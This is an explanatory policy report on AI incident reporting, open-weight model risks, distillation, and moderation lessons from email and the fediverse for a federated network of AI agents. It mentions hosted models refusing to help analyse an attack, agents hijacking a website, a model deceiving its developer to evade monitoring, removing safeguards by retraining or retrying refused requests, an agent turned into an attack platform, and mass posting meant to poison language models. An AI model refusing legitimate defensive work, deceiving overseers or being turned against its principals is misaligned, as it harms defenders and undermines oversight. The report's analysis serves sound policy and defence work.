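Much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from voluntary disclosure, which can leave gaps. Mission Local reports that in September 2026 Reuters tied OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which agents hijacked a German website. SB 53, California's law on the most capable models, requires developers to report critical safety incidents to Cal OES. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the deadline as 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But a Cal OES official told a state hearing in August 2026 that the attack on Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local.

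Arnold and Llerena explain how an AI system could break into another company's systems without clearly triggering a legal duty to report it. California, New York and Illinois use the same definition of a critical safety incident, which has four categories. Three apply only after harm has occurred. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, but only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. An investigator might need weeks to establish all this, and the report is supposed to provide the information needed to do so.

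One proposal would have developers report unexpected or revealing events before anyone gets hurt, including events that involve unreleased models. To limit the burden, a developer could send a short notice during the emergency and the details later. A spokesperson for Cal OES defended California's narrower law, SB 53, by saying it was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Limiting reports is reasonable, because an office that receives thousands of trivial ones may overlook a serious one, but SB 53's threshold also excludes the Hugging Face attack, which is hard to call trivial. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, has asked for a stronger law, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). A Carnegie Endowment report, *Trust but Verify* (2026), calls SB 53 a critical first step and says California still has to ensure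 that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

The European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 distinguishes two reporting duties in the European Union's AI Act. Article 73 covers serious incidents with *high-risk* systems, a legal category for uses such as some medical devices and recruitment tools. Article 55 requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office. The Commission issued a form for these reports in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. A provider has two days to report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the first report may be incomplete if the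 provider says what is missing. Providers are also asked to include relevant patterns from earlier monitoring, including near misses, on the form.

The summer's incidents have become a test case for these powers. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), drawing on Euronews reporting, says that the AI Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and sent them formal requests for information. Lawyers disagree about whether the act covers such tests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026). Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026) reports that the Commission was assessing the replies by early December and that formal investigations could begin that month, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales.

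Most members of a federation would fall outside these duties. The broadcaster does not develop frontier models, and its translation agent may not count as a high-risk system. Anyone can send a report to Cal OES through its confidential portal, but the law does not require the broadcaster to, and the hospital would not receive a warning through the portal. The members would have to specify in their own agreement who reports what to whom.

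Public records can show that a kind of failure is becoming more common. From 2027, Cal OES must publish a yearly summary of the reports it receives, without names. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs an AI Incidents Monitor, and the European Commission wants its own reporting to match the OECD's framework where possible. But a hospital that needs to know whether this morning's instructions are safe can't wait for these records. Reid and colleagues also point out that many failures never become public.

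### Deciding on the response beforehand

A member that receives a good warning may still not know what the others will do. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) finds this weakness in the policies of the leading AI developers. The policies specify which tests a company will run and which results will make it tighten its safeguards. They cover in much less detail how companies, governments and operators would act together after prevention has failed, so the people responsible might first discuss this during an emergency.

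Mengesha's explanation is that a company that keeps staff on standby, or slows down to prepare, pays the whole cost, while everyone shares the benefit. Uncertainty makes this problem worse. In experiments modelled on climate change, players who didn't know where the threshold for catastrophe lay contributed too little to avoid the catastrophe, even though they all wanted to avoid it.

Other fields have found partial solutions. The International Health Regulations set deadlines for countries to report dangerous outbreaks. The International Atomic Energy Agency has standard terms for classifying nuclear incidents, so people don't have to debate what counts as serious during one. Mengesha accepts that AI incidents are harder to classify, because a fault in one field can spread into another and psychological harm can build up slowly.

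Mengesha proposes a registry in which a public authority would publish scenarios and each organisation would file its planned response in advance. Each plan would state what triggers action, what the organisation will do and what resources it has set aside. The authority would look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. To discourage empty promises, organisations could post a bond and lose it if they failed to act on their triggers. Companies have reasons to resist, because a published trigger limits their freedom to decide later, and a badly chosen one could force an expensive shutdown over a false alarm. The registry is only a proposal, so nobody knows how many organisations would file honest plans.

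A federation could try a small version with its 200 members. In the first scenario, a shared translation model might have been halving doses in its translations since Tuesday. The 40 member hospitals might all file the same plan: switch the model off and telephone the region's one medical interpreting service. That plan would work if only one hospital needed the service, but not if all 40 called at once. The hospitals would have the same problem with a universal assistant, whose provider could switch off translation for all 40 in the same minute.

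## Does a federation spread dangerous capabilities?

Most members of a federation will want to replace a model that mistakenly halves medicine doses. But an attacker will want to keep a model that is good at breaking into computers, and can do so indefinitely once they have its weights. A federation could give more people access to such weights, depending on what its members need to take part.

### Access, control and copies

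A model's abilities can spread when more people can use it, change it or hold its weights. Someone with access sends requests to a model that another organisation runs, and that organisation can refuse the requests, keep records or close the account. A community can change a hosted model's behaviour through written instructions or the host's tuning service, but only within the host's limits. Someone with the weights can use and change the model without anyone else's permission or knowledge.

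| What a member wants to do | What it needs | Who can withdraw it |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange requests with other members' agents | Access to those agents | The members that run them |
| Apply its own written rules | Access to a model and control of its instructions | The host |
| Tune a model on its own archive | A host that offers tuning, or the weights | The host, or nobody if the member has the weights |
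| Keep all records in the building, or keep working if a provider closes | The weights | Nobody |

Members can therefore share protocols and set local rules without holding the model's weights. The hospital co-operative holds them only to keep patient records in the building.

The risk also depends on which weights the members hold. If the co-operative downloads a model that is already public, it adds almost nothing to the spread of dangerous capabilities, because an attacker could have downloaded the same file. The risk is greatest when members must hold the weights of a highly capable model that is not public, since a thief then needs to break into only one member's systems. If each member has a 1% chance per year of leaking its copy, independently of the others, the chance that at least one copy leaks within a year is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, with 10 members and about 87% with 200.

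A federation can usually avoid this risk. Tasks such as translating medicine instructions and booking vehicles require little of the ability that makes a model dangerous. Members could run smaller models for these tasks and rent the most capable models for the few that need them.

### How far open-weight models lag

Public models lag behind the best ones, so a member that runs a public model has a somewhat worse model. This lag also delays attackers who depend on public models.

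AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated in July 2026 that leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the frontier in hacking ability, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The four-month figure comes from 70 short tasks, on which GLM-5.2, released by the Chinese company Z.ai in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February. The seven-month figure comes from simulated attacks on whole networks. In one 32-step attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Opus 4.5 from November 2025.

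AISI considers the network results weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations. The simulations also have no active defenders, so attacking a well-protected company would be harder. But open-weight models are cheap to run. A long attempt cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model didn't get as far, but an attacker could run it about 71 times for the price of one attempt with Opus.

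*Open-weight models*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, gives a newer figure for GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2. In October, the model scored as high on Epoch AI's index of hacking ability as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

In general ability, Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models lagged the leading models by an average of four months between 1 January and 28 May 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the leading model had not been significantly better. The average lag would have been six months if Epoch had required the open-weight model to score strictly higher than the model it was catching up with. Epoch warns that both figures may be too low, because developers of open-weight models may tune them more heavily towards public tests and companies with closed models do not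 always release their best ones.

Other comparisons support the point about public tests. *How far behind are open models* used 17 benchmarks and found that open models lag by four to six months on public benchmarks but by eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see in advance. In May, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind.

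It isn't clear that the gap is closing. AISI's estimate for hacking fell, while Epoch's general estimate rose slightly from an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025. A model that is behind on average can also be strong at a dangerous skill. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, and beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The chairs of two US House committees cite a more worrying result in a report published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). In September an American developer found that GLM-5.3's maker had a model that could build complete *exploits*, programs or procedures that use a flaw to break into a system, about as well as Mythos Preview. Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release five months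 earlier. A hospital's defenders have to worry more about this skill than about the average gap.

### What defenders can do with a few months

The lag between the best closed models and public ones gives defenders time to prepare. Software companies with access to the closed models can search their products for flaws, write patches and get users to install them before attackers can find the same flaws with a public model.

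Suppose the lag is four months and a supplier spends two of them finding and correcting a flaw. If the federation's members install the correction at the pace assumed in the earlier example, almost all of them will have it by the end of the fourth month, apart from the ten that never update. A longer lag would hardly help those ten.

Publishing a correction also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to see what was wrong. Epoch AI tested this with the web browser Firefox, whose developers publish security corrections before users receive them. GLM-5.3 turned such corrections into working one-click exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. An attacker therefore doesn't need a model good enough to discover the flaw. Suppliers can reduce this danger by shipping corrections sooner after publishing them, and members can install updates automatically.

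Open-weight models also help defenders, as Hugging Face found when the hosted models refused to analyse the attack on the company. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system able to stop one attack can stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos, of the safety organisation SaferAI, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. They disagree partly about who the defenders are. One supplier's correction can protect millions of users, which supports Delangue's view, but it protects a hospital only after the hospital installs it.

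Defenders may have much less of a chance against biological threats. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, worries that a sufficiently capable model could help someone quickly weaponise a virus with widely available materials. Defending against the virus would take years even in the best case, as vaccine production did during the Covid pandemic, so a lag of four months, or even ten, would help little.

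### Why safeguards come off downloaded weights

A model's host can watch for misuse, filter dangerous answers, ban users and fix a safeguard when someone finds a way around it. All of this depends on controlling the computers that run the model. A person who downloads the weights can run the model without the filter or the monitoring.

The model's training to refuse harmful requests is stored in its weights, but the new owner can train it away. Ordinary tuning weakens refusals even by accident, and doing so on purpose is easier. The House chairs estimate that stripping the safeguards from GLM-5.3's weights costs a few thousand dollars in computing. An attacker therefore gets nearly all of the model's abilities for a tiny fraction of its development cost.

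Some open-weight models have few safeguards to remove. In AISI's hacking tests, DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, but AISI got past this by retrying a few times. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's safeguards allowed it to help develop exploits and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models it was compared with. GLM-5.2 seemed harder to trick or hijack than other Chinese models, but this only helps members who use the model honestly. It does not restrain an owner who wants to misuse it.

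### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

Safeguards would last longer if the model had never learned the dangerous material. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) tests this approach for biological threats. The researchers used a list of terms to flag suspicious documents in the training text, then a classifier to decide which of those to remove. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, so the filtered models had little of this knowledge to begin with.

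Researchers imitated an attacker by trying to teach the filtered models the missing material. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on 300 million word fragments about biological threats, more than ten times what safeguards added after training could withstand. The researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

This is the best result so far for a defence that survives downloading, but it has gaps. A filtered model could still use dangerous information that someone put in its prompt or that a search tool found. GLM-5.3 has about 46 times as many parameters as the models in the experiment, and larger models may work out more of the missing knowledge from what remains. Filtering is also harder for some subjects than others. A hospital needs a model that understands infectious diseases, so the filter would have to keep information about treating an infection and remove information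 about making one worse. Hacking is probably harder still, because a programmer fixing a flaw needs to understand how someone could exploit it.

Modular training is meant to confine a sensitive subject to a separate part of the network, which a developer could leave out of a published version. Amodei describes recent research on it by Anthropic and the company AE Studio as promising. The method would be useful to a federation because one base model could come in several versions, with the sensitive part available only on the host's computers.

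### Attacking a model before releasing it

A developer that expects people to remove a model's safeguards can remove them first and measure what the model can then do. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI did this before it released its open-weight model gpt-oss. OpenAI trained one version to be as capable as possible at tasks related to creating biological threats and let it browse the web, and trained another on hacking competitions.

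Both versions did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3, which was below OpenAI's threshold for high risk in these fields. In biology, gpt-oss may have slightly exceeded what other open-weight models could do. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

The method is much more informative than testing a model with its refusals intact. But better tuning methods and tools will appear after the release, when OpenAI can no longer withdraw the weights. Also, if developers compare each new model with existing open-weight ones and may release it when it is only slightly more dangerous, the total danger can grow a great deal without any single release looking reckless.

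Z.ai took a more limited precaution in August 2026. It published GLM-5.3's test scores but held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners evaluated the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. It then released the weights under a licence that lets almost anyone use and change the model. OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, permanently require organisations to register before using the models most capable of building exploits. Z.ai's delay let partners find and correct some flaws, but two months later Epoch AI was using GLM-5.3 to build the Firefox exploits.

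Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) list 16 unsolved technical problems in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, covering training data, training methods, evaluation, deployment and the monitoring of models after release. Monitoring has become a practical concern in 2026. The House chairs note that a company can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing its origin. AISI concludes that no current approach guarantees safety, though combining several could meaningfully reduce the risk.

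### Copying a model through its answers

A dangerous ability can also spread when nobody shares weights. In *distillation*, a developer collects a strong model's answers to many requests and trains another model to imitate them. It works like the supervised tuning described earlier, except that a model writes the examples. This takes far less computing than developing the same skills from scratch.

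A universal assistant is as exposed to distillation as a hosted model in a federation, and perhaps a more attractive target. Someone who wants a million answers can spread the requests over 20,000 accounts, and 50 questions from each account looks like ordinary use. The provider can search for accounts that share payment details or send related questions, but it can't stop answering questions.

The House chairs say that Chinese developers have used networks of intermediaries and fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers on a large scale. In July 2026 the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused the Chinese company Moonshot of distilling Anthropic's leading model to train Kimi K3, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026). CAISI found that Kimi K3 outperformed GLM-5.2 at developing exploits.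 If Kratsios is right, abilities passed from a closed, hosted model to one that anyone can download.

Accounts differ on how much of Chinese models' strength comes from distillation. Amodei thinks it can bring them to within a few months of American models but cannot make them equal or better. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* argues that a simpler explanation for Z.ai's results is that the company is very good at its work and has been developing this line of models longer than almost anyone. Both could be true, since distillation may save a skilled company time without supplying the skill. In that case, stopping distillation would lengthen the lag somewhat but not end the supply of strong open-weight models.

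Distillation also has many legitimate uses, including making the cheap specialised models that a federation might want. In July, more than 150 companies, including Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Meta, signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter published by Microsoft. They defend distillation as a widely used technique and want the law to treat unlawful extraction from closed models separately. For a federation that rents a model, this distinction depends on the contract. A member that distils the host's model into a small translation model may save its community money while breaking the host's terms.

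### Whether to restrict open weights

The House chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published their report on 20 November 2026. They compare Chinese open-weight models with network equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which small American carriers bought because it was cheap and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove the equipment. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists several of the chairs' 12 recommendations, including an American open-weight initiative, a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and an "AI bill of materials", which would record the models inside a product. Whatever its policy on China, a federation could use such a record to supply information that A2A's agent card leaves out.

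These recommendations deal mostly with dependence on China. They would do less about misuse, as Amodei pointed out in July, when officials were reportedly considering a ban on American companies' use of Chinese models. Such a ban probably wouldn't stop criminals, who would still have the same weights. Amodei wants three other measures: stricter controls on chips, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed.

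Nvidia and its fellow signatories also oppose blanket bans. They accept that a developer loses control of weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that relying on a few closed models would create a few points of failure, and that more people can find and repair weaknesses in an open model. Amodei, whose company did not sign, agrees that open weights increase competition and customers' control. He disputes that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers, and wants each model tested to settle this. Both companies have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that open-weight models run on, and Anthropic sells access to closed models that compete with them, although Amodei denies wanting protection from competition.

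Governments have few ways to control weights once they are public. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, say that the United States has no legal tools for regulating published weights. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious one, because a developer needs many of them to train a leading model and customs officers can stop shipments. Restricting exports to a company may not stop it from releasing a dangerous model. The House chairs note that Z.ai was already on the US Entity List, which restricts American exports to it, when it released the most capable open-weight model for hacking that US government testers had seen.

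Another possibility is to decide how openly to release a model before publishing it, based on what it can do. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes tiers of openness based on risk assessments and demonstrated safety. Cheung and Wang see the Chinese government moving towards a similar system, in which companies could release basic models freely, would need a security review for leading ones and would have to keep the most sensitive ones inside China. The White House has a voluntary framework for reviewing the hacking abilities of certain closed models, but The Next Web reports that it does not yet cover open ones. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, argues that the US government should make safer open-weight models a national priority, so that people who want to download a model have a better choice.

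A tiered system would suit the invented federation fairly well. The broadcaster and the hospital could still hold the weights of models that translate and summarise, and would rent access to any model that could find flaws in a power company's software. The boundary between the tiers is hard to place because one model often has both kinds of ability. A boundary based on today's tests would also need revising every few months.

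### Independence from companies and governments

Restricting weights also has a drawback for countries and communities that don't want to depend on someone else's permission. In 2026 the US Commerce Department banned Anthropic's Fable 5 and then reversed the decision. An article in Lawfare, a publication on national-security law, describes a loss of trust among users abroad that will be hard to repair. The Japanese laboratory Sakana advertised its own model as free from the risk of export controls, and even the American defence contractor Palantir advised customers around the world to use open-weight models so that they could "control their fate".

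Open weights give a country a copy that nobody can switch off, but they don't make it fully independent. Another Lawfare article compares Chinese open-weight models with the telephone networks that Chinese companies built in Ethiopia. Ethiopia needed years and a second Chinese supplier to regain some bargaining power. The model may be free, but a country still needs chips, data centres and engineers to run it. The House chairs add that some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

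The supply of new models could also stop. The Wire China (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limiting overseas access to their most advanced models, with options that went as far as barring public release. In October China announced draft export controls, the subject of *A Closing Door on Open Weights?* by CNAS, a Washington research institute. But *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that observers had expected a crackdown since January 2025 and that Chinese companies kept publishing models anyway. If the supply did stop, members could keep running the models they had, but these would fall further behind each year.

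A provider's ability to see and stop what its users do endangers some of them. In the Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Alex Gladstein of the Human Rights Foundation describes a dissident planning a protest overnight. If she uses a hosted assistant, the company can read her requests and a government can demand them. A model on her own laptop leaves no record with a company. Many people in authoritarian countries also lack a credit card that a foreign provider will accept, but they can download a model without one.

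Gladstein concedes that models small enough for a phone can't yet run the agents that activists need. That will probably change, since Epoch AI found in 2025 that models that fit on a consumer graphics card match the best models' performance within a year or less. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* discusses the same trade-off: only open weights can make an AI model truly the user's property, but nobody can then keep it from criminals. A developer that publishes weights can't close a criminal's account or hand over a dissident's messages, whereas a host can do the first and may have to do the second.

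## How well do federated networks keep out people who abuse them?

Each of the invented federation's 200 members can shut out its own users but has no power over anybody else's. Email and federated social media have the same limitation. Email has connected separately run servers since the 1980s, and federated social media has done so on a much smaller scale since about 2008.

### Why email let anyone send

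Email's basic protocol lets any server deliver a message to any other without prior agreement. The sender fills in the "From" address, and the original protocol had no way to check it, so anyone with a computer could send a million messages in a bank's name at almost no cost.

Email server operators first responded to spam with shared blocklists of the network addresses that send it. If a message arrives from 192.0.2.7, the receiving server looks up the name 7.2.0.192 under the blocklist's domain. Any answer means the address is on the list, and the server can refuse the message before reading it. This way, one operator's bad experience can protect thousands of others. But a spammer can move to a new address within hours, and the old address's next owner inherits the bad record. Some lists also block whole ranges of neighbouring addresses, so a school's email can be blocked because another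 customer of the same hosting company sent spam.

Three later standards tie a message to a domain name, such as hospital.example:

| Standard | What the receiving server checks | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| SPF | Whether the sending computer is on a list that the domain's owner publishes | A forwarded message arrives from the forwarder's computer, which isn't on the list |
| DKIM | Whether the message's cryptographic signature matches a key that the domain's owner publishes | A mailing list that adds a footer breaks the signature |
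| DMARC | Whether the domain in the visible "From" line matches one that SPF or DKIM has confirmed | A message can fail both checks on the way through an honest forwarder |

Engineers have found it hard to verify forwarded email. Under a scheme called ARC, each server that forwards a message signs a statement that the message was genuine when it arrived, and the receiver decides which forwarders to trust. According to Word to the Wise's *DKIM2* (2026), most receivers report that they can't use or trust these statements, and an IETF group is preparing to retire ARC. DKIM2, a proposed successor to DKIM, would have each forwarder record the exact changes it made. The receiver could then undo the changes and check the original signature without having to trust the forwarders.

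DKIM2 is also meant to stop attackers from resending one validly signed message to thousands of new victims to exploit the signer's good reputation, a trick that Postbox Services' *DKIM2* describes. The specifications were still drafts in October 2026, according to the email company Suped. Agents that pass requests along will probably face the same problem as forwarders. If a request reaches the city's agent through three others, the city learns little from each one having vouched for the one before.

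Two servers can also apply the same standard and get different results. Until its recent revision, DMARC relied on a separate file to work out which domain is responsible for an address such as a.mail.example.com. *DMARCbis, RFC 9989 and the DNS Tree Walk* explains that servers with different copies of that file could identify different domains as responsible.

### What the 2024 rules achieved

A spammer can buy a domain for a few dollars, sign every message correctly and pass all three checks. But the spammer can no longer easily use the hospital's name, and receivers can attach a reputation to the name the spammer does use.

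DMARC had existed for about twelve years when Google and Yahoo pressed bulk senders to use it. In *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, Google said that many bulk senders had not secured their systems, which let attackers hide among them. From February 2024, anyone who sent 5,000 or more messages a day to Gmail accounts had to authenticate them, make it easy to unsubscribe and avoid sending unwanted mail. According to TechRadar's *Gmail is getting tough on spam*, Google first returned temporary errors for a small share of the offending messages, then gradually began rejecting messages in April. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* says enforcement became stricter in November 2025.

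Google reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, a drop of 265 billion in 2024, and that 50% more bulk senders followed good security practice. These figures come from a Forbes report quoted in Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. Valimail, which sells authentication services, also saw 2.5 million domains adopt the standards in the first 60 days of the year. An earlier rule requiring some form of authentication for every message to Gmail had already cut unauthenticated messages by 75%.

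These effects are large, but the figures count unauthenticated mail rather than spam, so a spammer who starts signing messages correctly is no longer counted. The 265 billion messages over a year also come to about 0.7 billion a day, while Gmail's filters were blocking nearly 15 billion unwanted messages a day in 2023 (SiliconANGLE, 2023). Authentication helps the filters, but they still have to block most unwanted mail.

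Gmail and Yahoo's rules for email senders place a disproportionate burden on small operators. Some of the rules apply to everyone who writes to a Gmail or Yahoo address, whatever the volume, according to the City of Montreal's *Changes at Gmail and Yahoo starting from February 1st, 2024*. In a survey by the email company Mailgun, 36.9% of senders were not familiar with the new requirements, and high-volume senders knew them better than others. A housing association with its own mail server has to publish several technical records correctly and keep up with changes, or pay a large provider to do it. Email remains open to anyone in principle, but the two companies wrote these rules without giving operators like the housing association a vote.

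### Cutting off a server

Mastodon is free software for running a social network. Anyone can install it on a server and set the rules for that server's users. Those users can follow people on thousands of other servers through a shared protocol called ActivityPub. People call the whole network the fediverse. If one server tolerates abuse, the administrators of other servers can block it completely, which they call *defederation*. IFTAS, a non-profit that supports volunteer moderators, publishes lists of servers to block.

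In November 2026 the FBI seized a Mastodon server that hosted explicit and potentially illegal material. According to IFTAS's *Statement on Recent FBI Domain Seizure of a Social Web Domain* (2026), 92.6% of the services it monitors were already blocking that server. Separate administrators can therefore mostly reach the same decision without a central authority, at least in an extreme case. But the rest had not blocked it, and the server stayed online until the FBI seized it.

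David Thiel, a researcher at the Stanford Internet Observatory, called defederation a blunt instrument that lets the damage continue. We Distribute, a publication about the fediverse, adds that a server everyone has cut off operates with even less scrutiny. Likewise, if a federation of AI systems expelled a member that helps fraudsters, the fraudsters could still use that member's model against the public.

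### Child abuse images on Mastodon

*Child Safety on Federated Social Media* (Thiel and DiResta, 2023) measured how much abuse was getting through. According to We Distribute's *Digesting the “Child Safety on Federated Social Media” Report*, the researchers ran two days of public posts from the top 25 accessible Mastodon servers through PhotoDNA, Microsoft software that turns an image into a short code, called a *hash*, and compares it with the hashes of known abuse images. The researchers didn't store any images themselves and reported the matches to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children.

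PhotoDNA found 112 matches for known child sexual abuse material in about 325,000 posts, or 34 per 100,000. The first appeared about five minutes into a test run. Nearly 2,000 posts used hashtags associated with trading such material. Most of the matches came from one Japanese server, but some came from large mainstream servers, and posts spread from server to server. When the original server removed a post, it didn't consistently send deletion instructions to the servers that held copies.

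The count is a minimum, because the method finds only known images in public posts. The average is misleading, because one server accounted for so much of the count. The study also doesn't show that federated networks are worse than centralized ones. We Distribute says the report itself describes the problem as much more frequent on Instagram and Twitter.

But the large companies had tools that volunteers lacked. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Addressing Child Exploitation on Federated Social Media* points out that developers built PhotoDNA and similar systems for centrally managed services. If thousands of servers queried PhotoDNA about the same image, they could overwhelm it. If each server had its own copy of the hash list, abusers could obtain one and learn how to avoid detection. IFTAS (2023) also found that child-safety bodies were not open to working with thousands of separate operators.

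One of the study's recommendations was to let a server attach a statement to an image saying that the server had already checked it, so that other servers would not have to. This would have the same weakness as ARC, because a server that wanted to distribute the images could attach a false statement.

Shared detection worked when somebody paid for it. IFTAS's *Content Classification System Post Mortem* (2025) describes a pilot that checked images for eight servers with about 450,000 accounts. Over 26 weeks it processed 1.86 million files and reported 80 of them to the authorities, or 4.29 per 100,000 files. This rate can't be compared directly with Stanford's, which counts posts. The eight servers had also volunteered for checks, and IFTAS expects criminals to prefer servers without them. Hash lists from child-protection charities worked far better than commercial ones, which caused most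 of the false alarms. The pilot closed for lack of money, and *Fediverse Report #106* records that IFTAS shut down most of its other services at the same time.

Small services have since gained some options. IFTAS's *IWF Offers Fediverse a Way to Block CSAM* (2025) welcomed Image Intercept, a checking tool that the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity, offers to small sites. In July 2025 IFTAS was still working out whether the tool worked with Mastodon and what it would cost volunteers. IWF's *Image Intercept* says the number of matches rises daily but does not show how many come from federated servers.

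Paying for shared tools is still a problem. FediDay's *Safety as Public Infrastructure?* (2026), a conference session announcement, describes moderation on the fediverse as mostly volunteer work with scarce resources. The newer network around Bluesky, which runs on a different protocol, AT Protocol, has better-funded moderation, but critical parts of it depend on one American company.

### Looking for the least guarded server

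Automated attacks in the autumn of 2026 put these volunteers under more pressure. In September somebody began creating Mastodon accounts in bulk. According to IFTAS's *“Boom Protocol” Spam* (2026), the attacker changed methods several times within days and quickly overcame each defence. IFTAS asked administrators not to publish details of their countermeasures, because the attacker might read them. The administrators had to share them in private messages instead, whereas a central company can test a countermeasure in secret and turn it on for everybody.

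Szell (2026), who helps run a server for data scientists, reported that sign-up attempts by AI bots had risen by more than 1,000% in a few weeks. Mastodon's engineers, quoted in *購読スパムとかフォローだけスパムとか* (Spiegel, 2026), expected that a fix would need deep changes to the sign-up process, which might stop existing apps from registering users.

One server's weak security also makes work for the others. In October attackers took over accounts, apparently with stolen passwords, and used the accounts to send links that reportedly led to malicious software. IFTAS's *“share.google” Spam* (2026) quotes an administrator who had suspended hundreds of hijacked accounts in 48 hours, only two of them from the administrator's own server.

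A Russian state-sponsored network known as Portal Kombat turned to AT Protocol in November 2026, after more than a year of activity on ActivityPub. It chooses its servers deliberately. IFTAS's *Portal Kombat Activity Shifting to AT Protocol PDS Operations* (2026) reports that the network registers accounts on servers that are open to anyone and may have nobody monitoring them. The accounts post thousands of copies of the same text to flood language models with pro-Russian content.

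Portal Kombat creates only a handful of accounts a day on each server, too few to trigger limits on the rate of sign-ups. If it created five a day on each of 50 servers, each administrator would see only five of the 250 new accounts, and finding the rest would require comparing all the servers. IFTAS tries to make that comparison with a shared tracking list. It also advises operators who don't monitor their servers to stop accepting new accounts or to require invitations.

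### What an AI provider can see

The provider of a universal assistant, like the company that runs a centralized network, can compare all its users, ban an account and search every conversation for a technique it has found in one. Anthropic's analysis of attackers who used its models shows how useful this can be. Attackers no longer need great technical skill to work through every stage of an attack. The techniques they asked about, unlike the Anthropic product they used, revealed how dangerous they were, so the company can look for those techniques.

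Anthropic expects this signal to weaken as more attackers ask for the same things. It expects the most dangerous attackers to stand out instead by the software they build around the model to link many steps together. Much of that software can run on the attackers' own computers, where the provider can see only the requests the software sends. The law firm Mishcon de Reya cites a case from Anthropic's data in which a state-sponsored group used MCP, the protocol for connecting agents to tools, to turn Anthropic's coding agent into an autonomous attack platform.

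Mishcon de Reya also points out that Anthropic can observe misuse only of its own models. The most capable attackers may use other models to avoid being observed, so Anthropic's data probably understates what they do. If misuse falls on one provider's service, attackers may have given up or moved to another.

Like a Mastodon administrator, each member of a federation sees only part of the network's activity. Suppose each member takes two days to notice and ban a fraudster, who then opens an account with the next member. With 200 members, the fraudster could continue for 400 days. If members shared bans immediately, the first ban would stop the fraudster across the federation, unless they returned under another name, a problem that a universal provider also faces.

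Sharing bans also spreads mistakes. Suppose a federation has a million users, 100 of whom are abusers, and its detection software catches 90 of them but wrongly flags 0.1% of everybody else. The federation would ban about 1,000 innocent people. If bans are local, a tenant wrongly banned from the housing association's assistant can still arrange transport through the city's. A shared ban would cut the tenant off from both, as would a mistaken ban by a universal provider.

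### Safe models in combination

An abuser can also use several members at once. Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, found that people can misuse models in combination even when each is safe by itself. In their tests, combinations of models produced insecure code, explicit images, hacking scripts and manipulative tweets at much higher rates than any of the models did alone. They concluded that even a perfectly well-behaved leading model could contribute to misuse without producing anything malicious. The models they tested are now more than two years old, so the rates would be different today.

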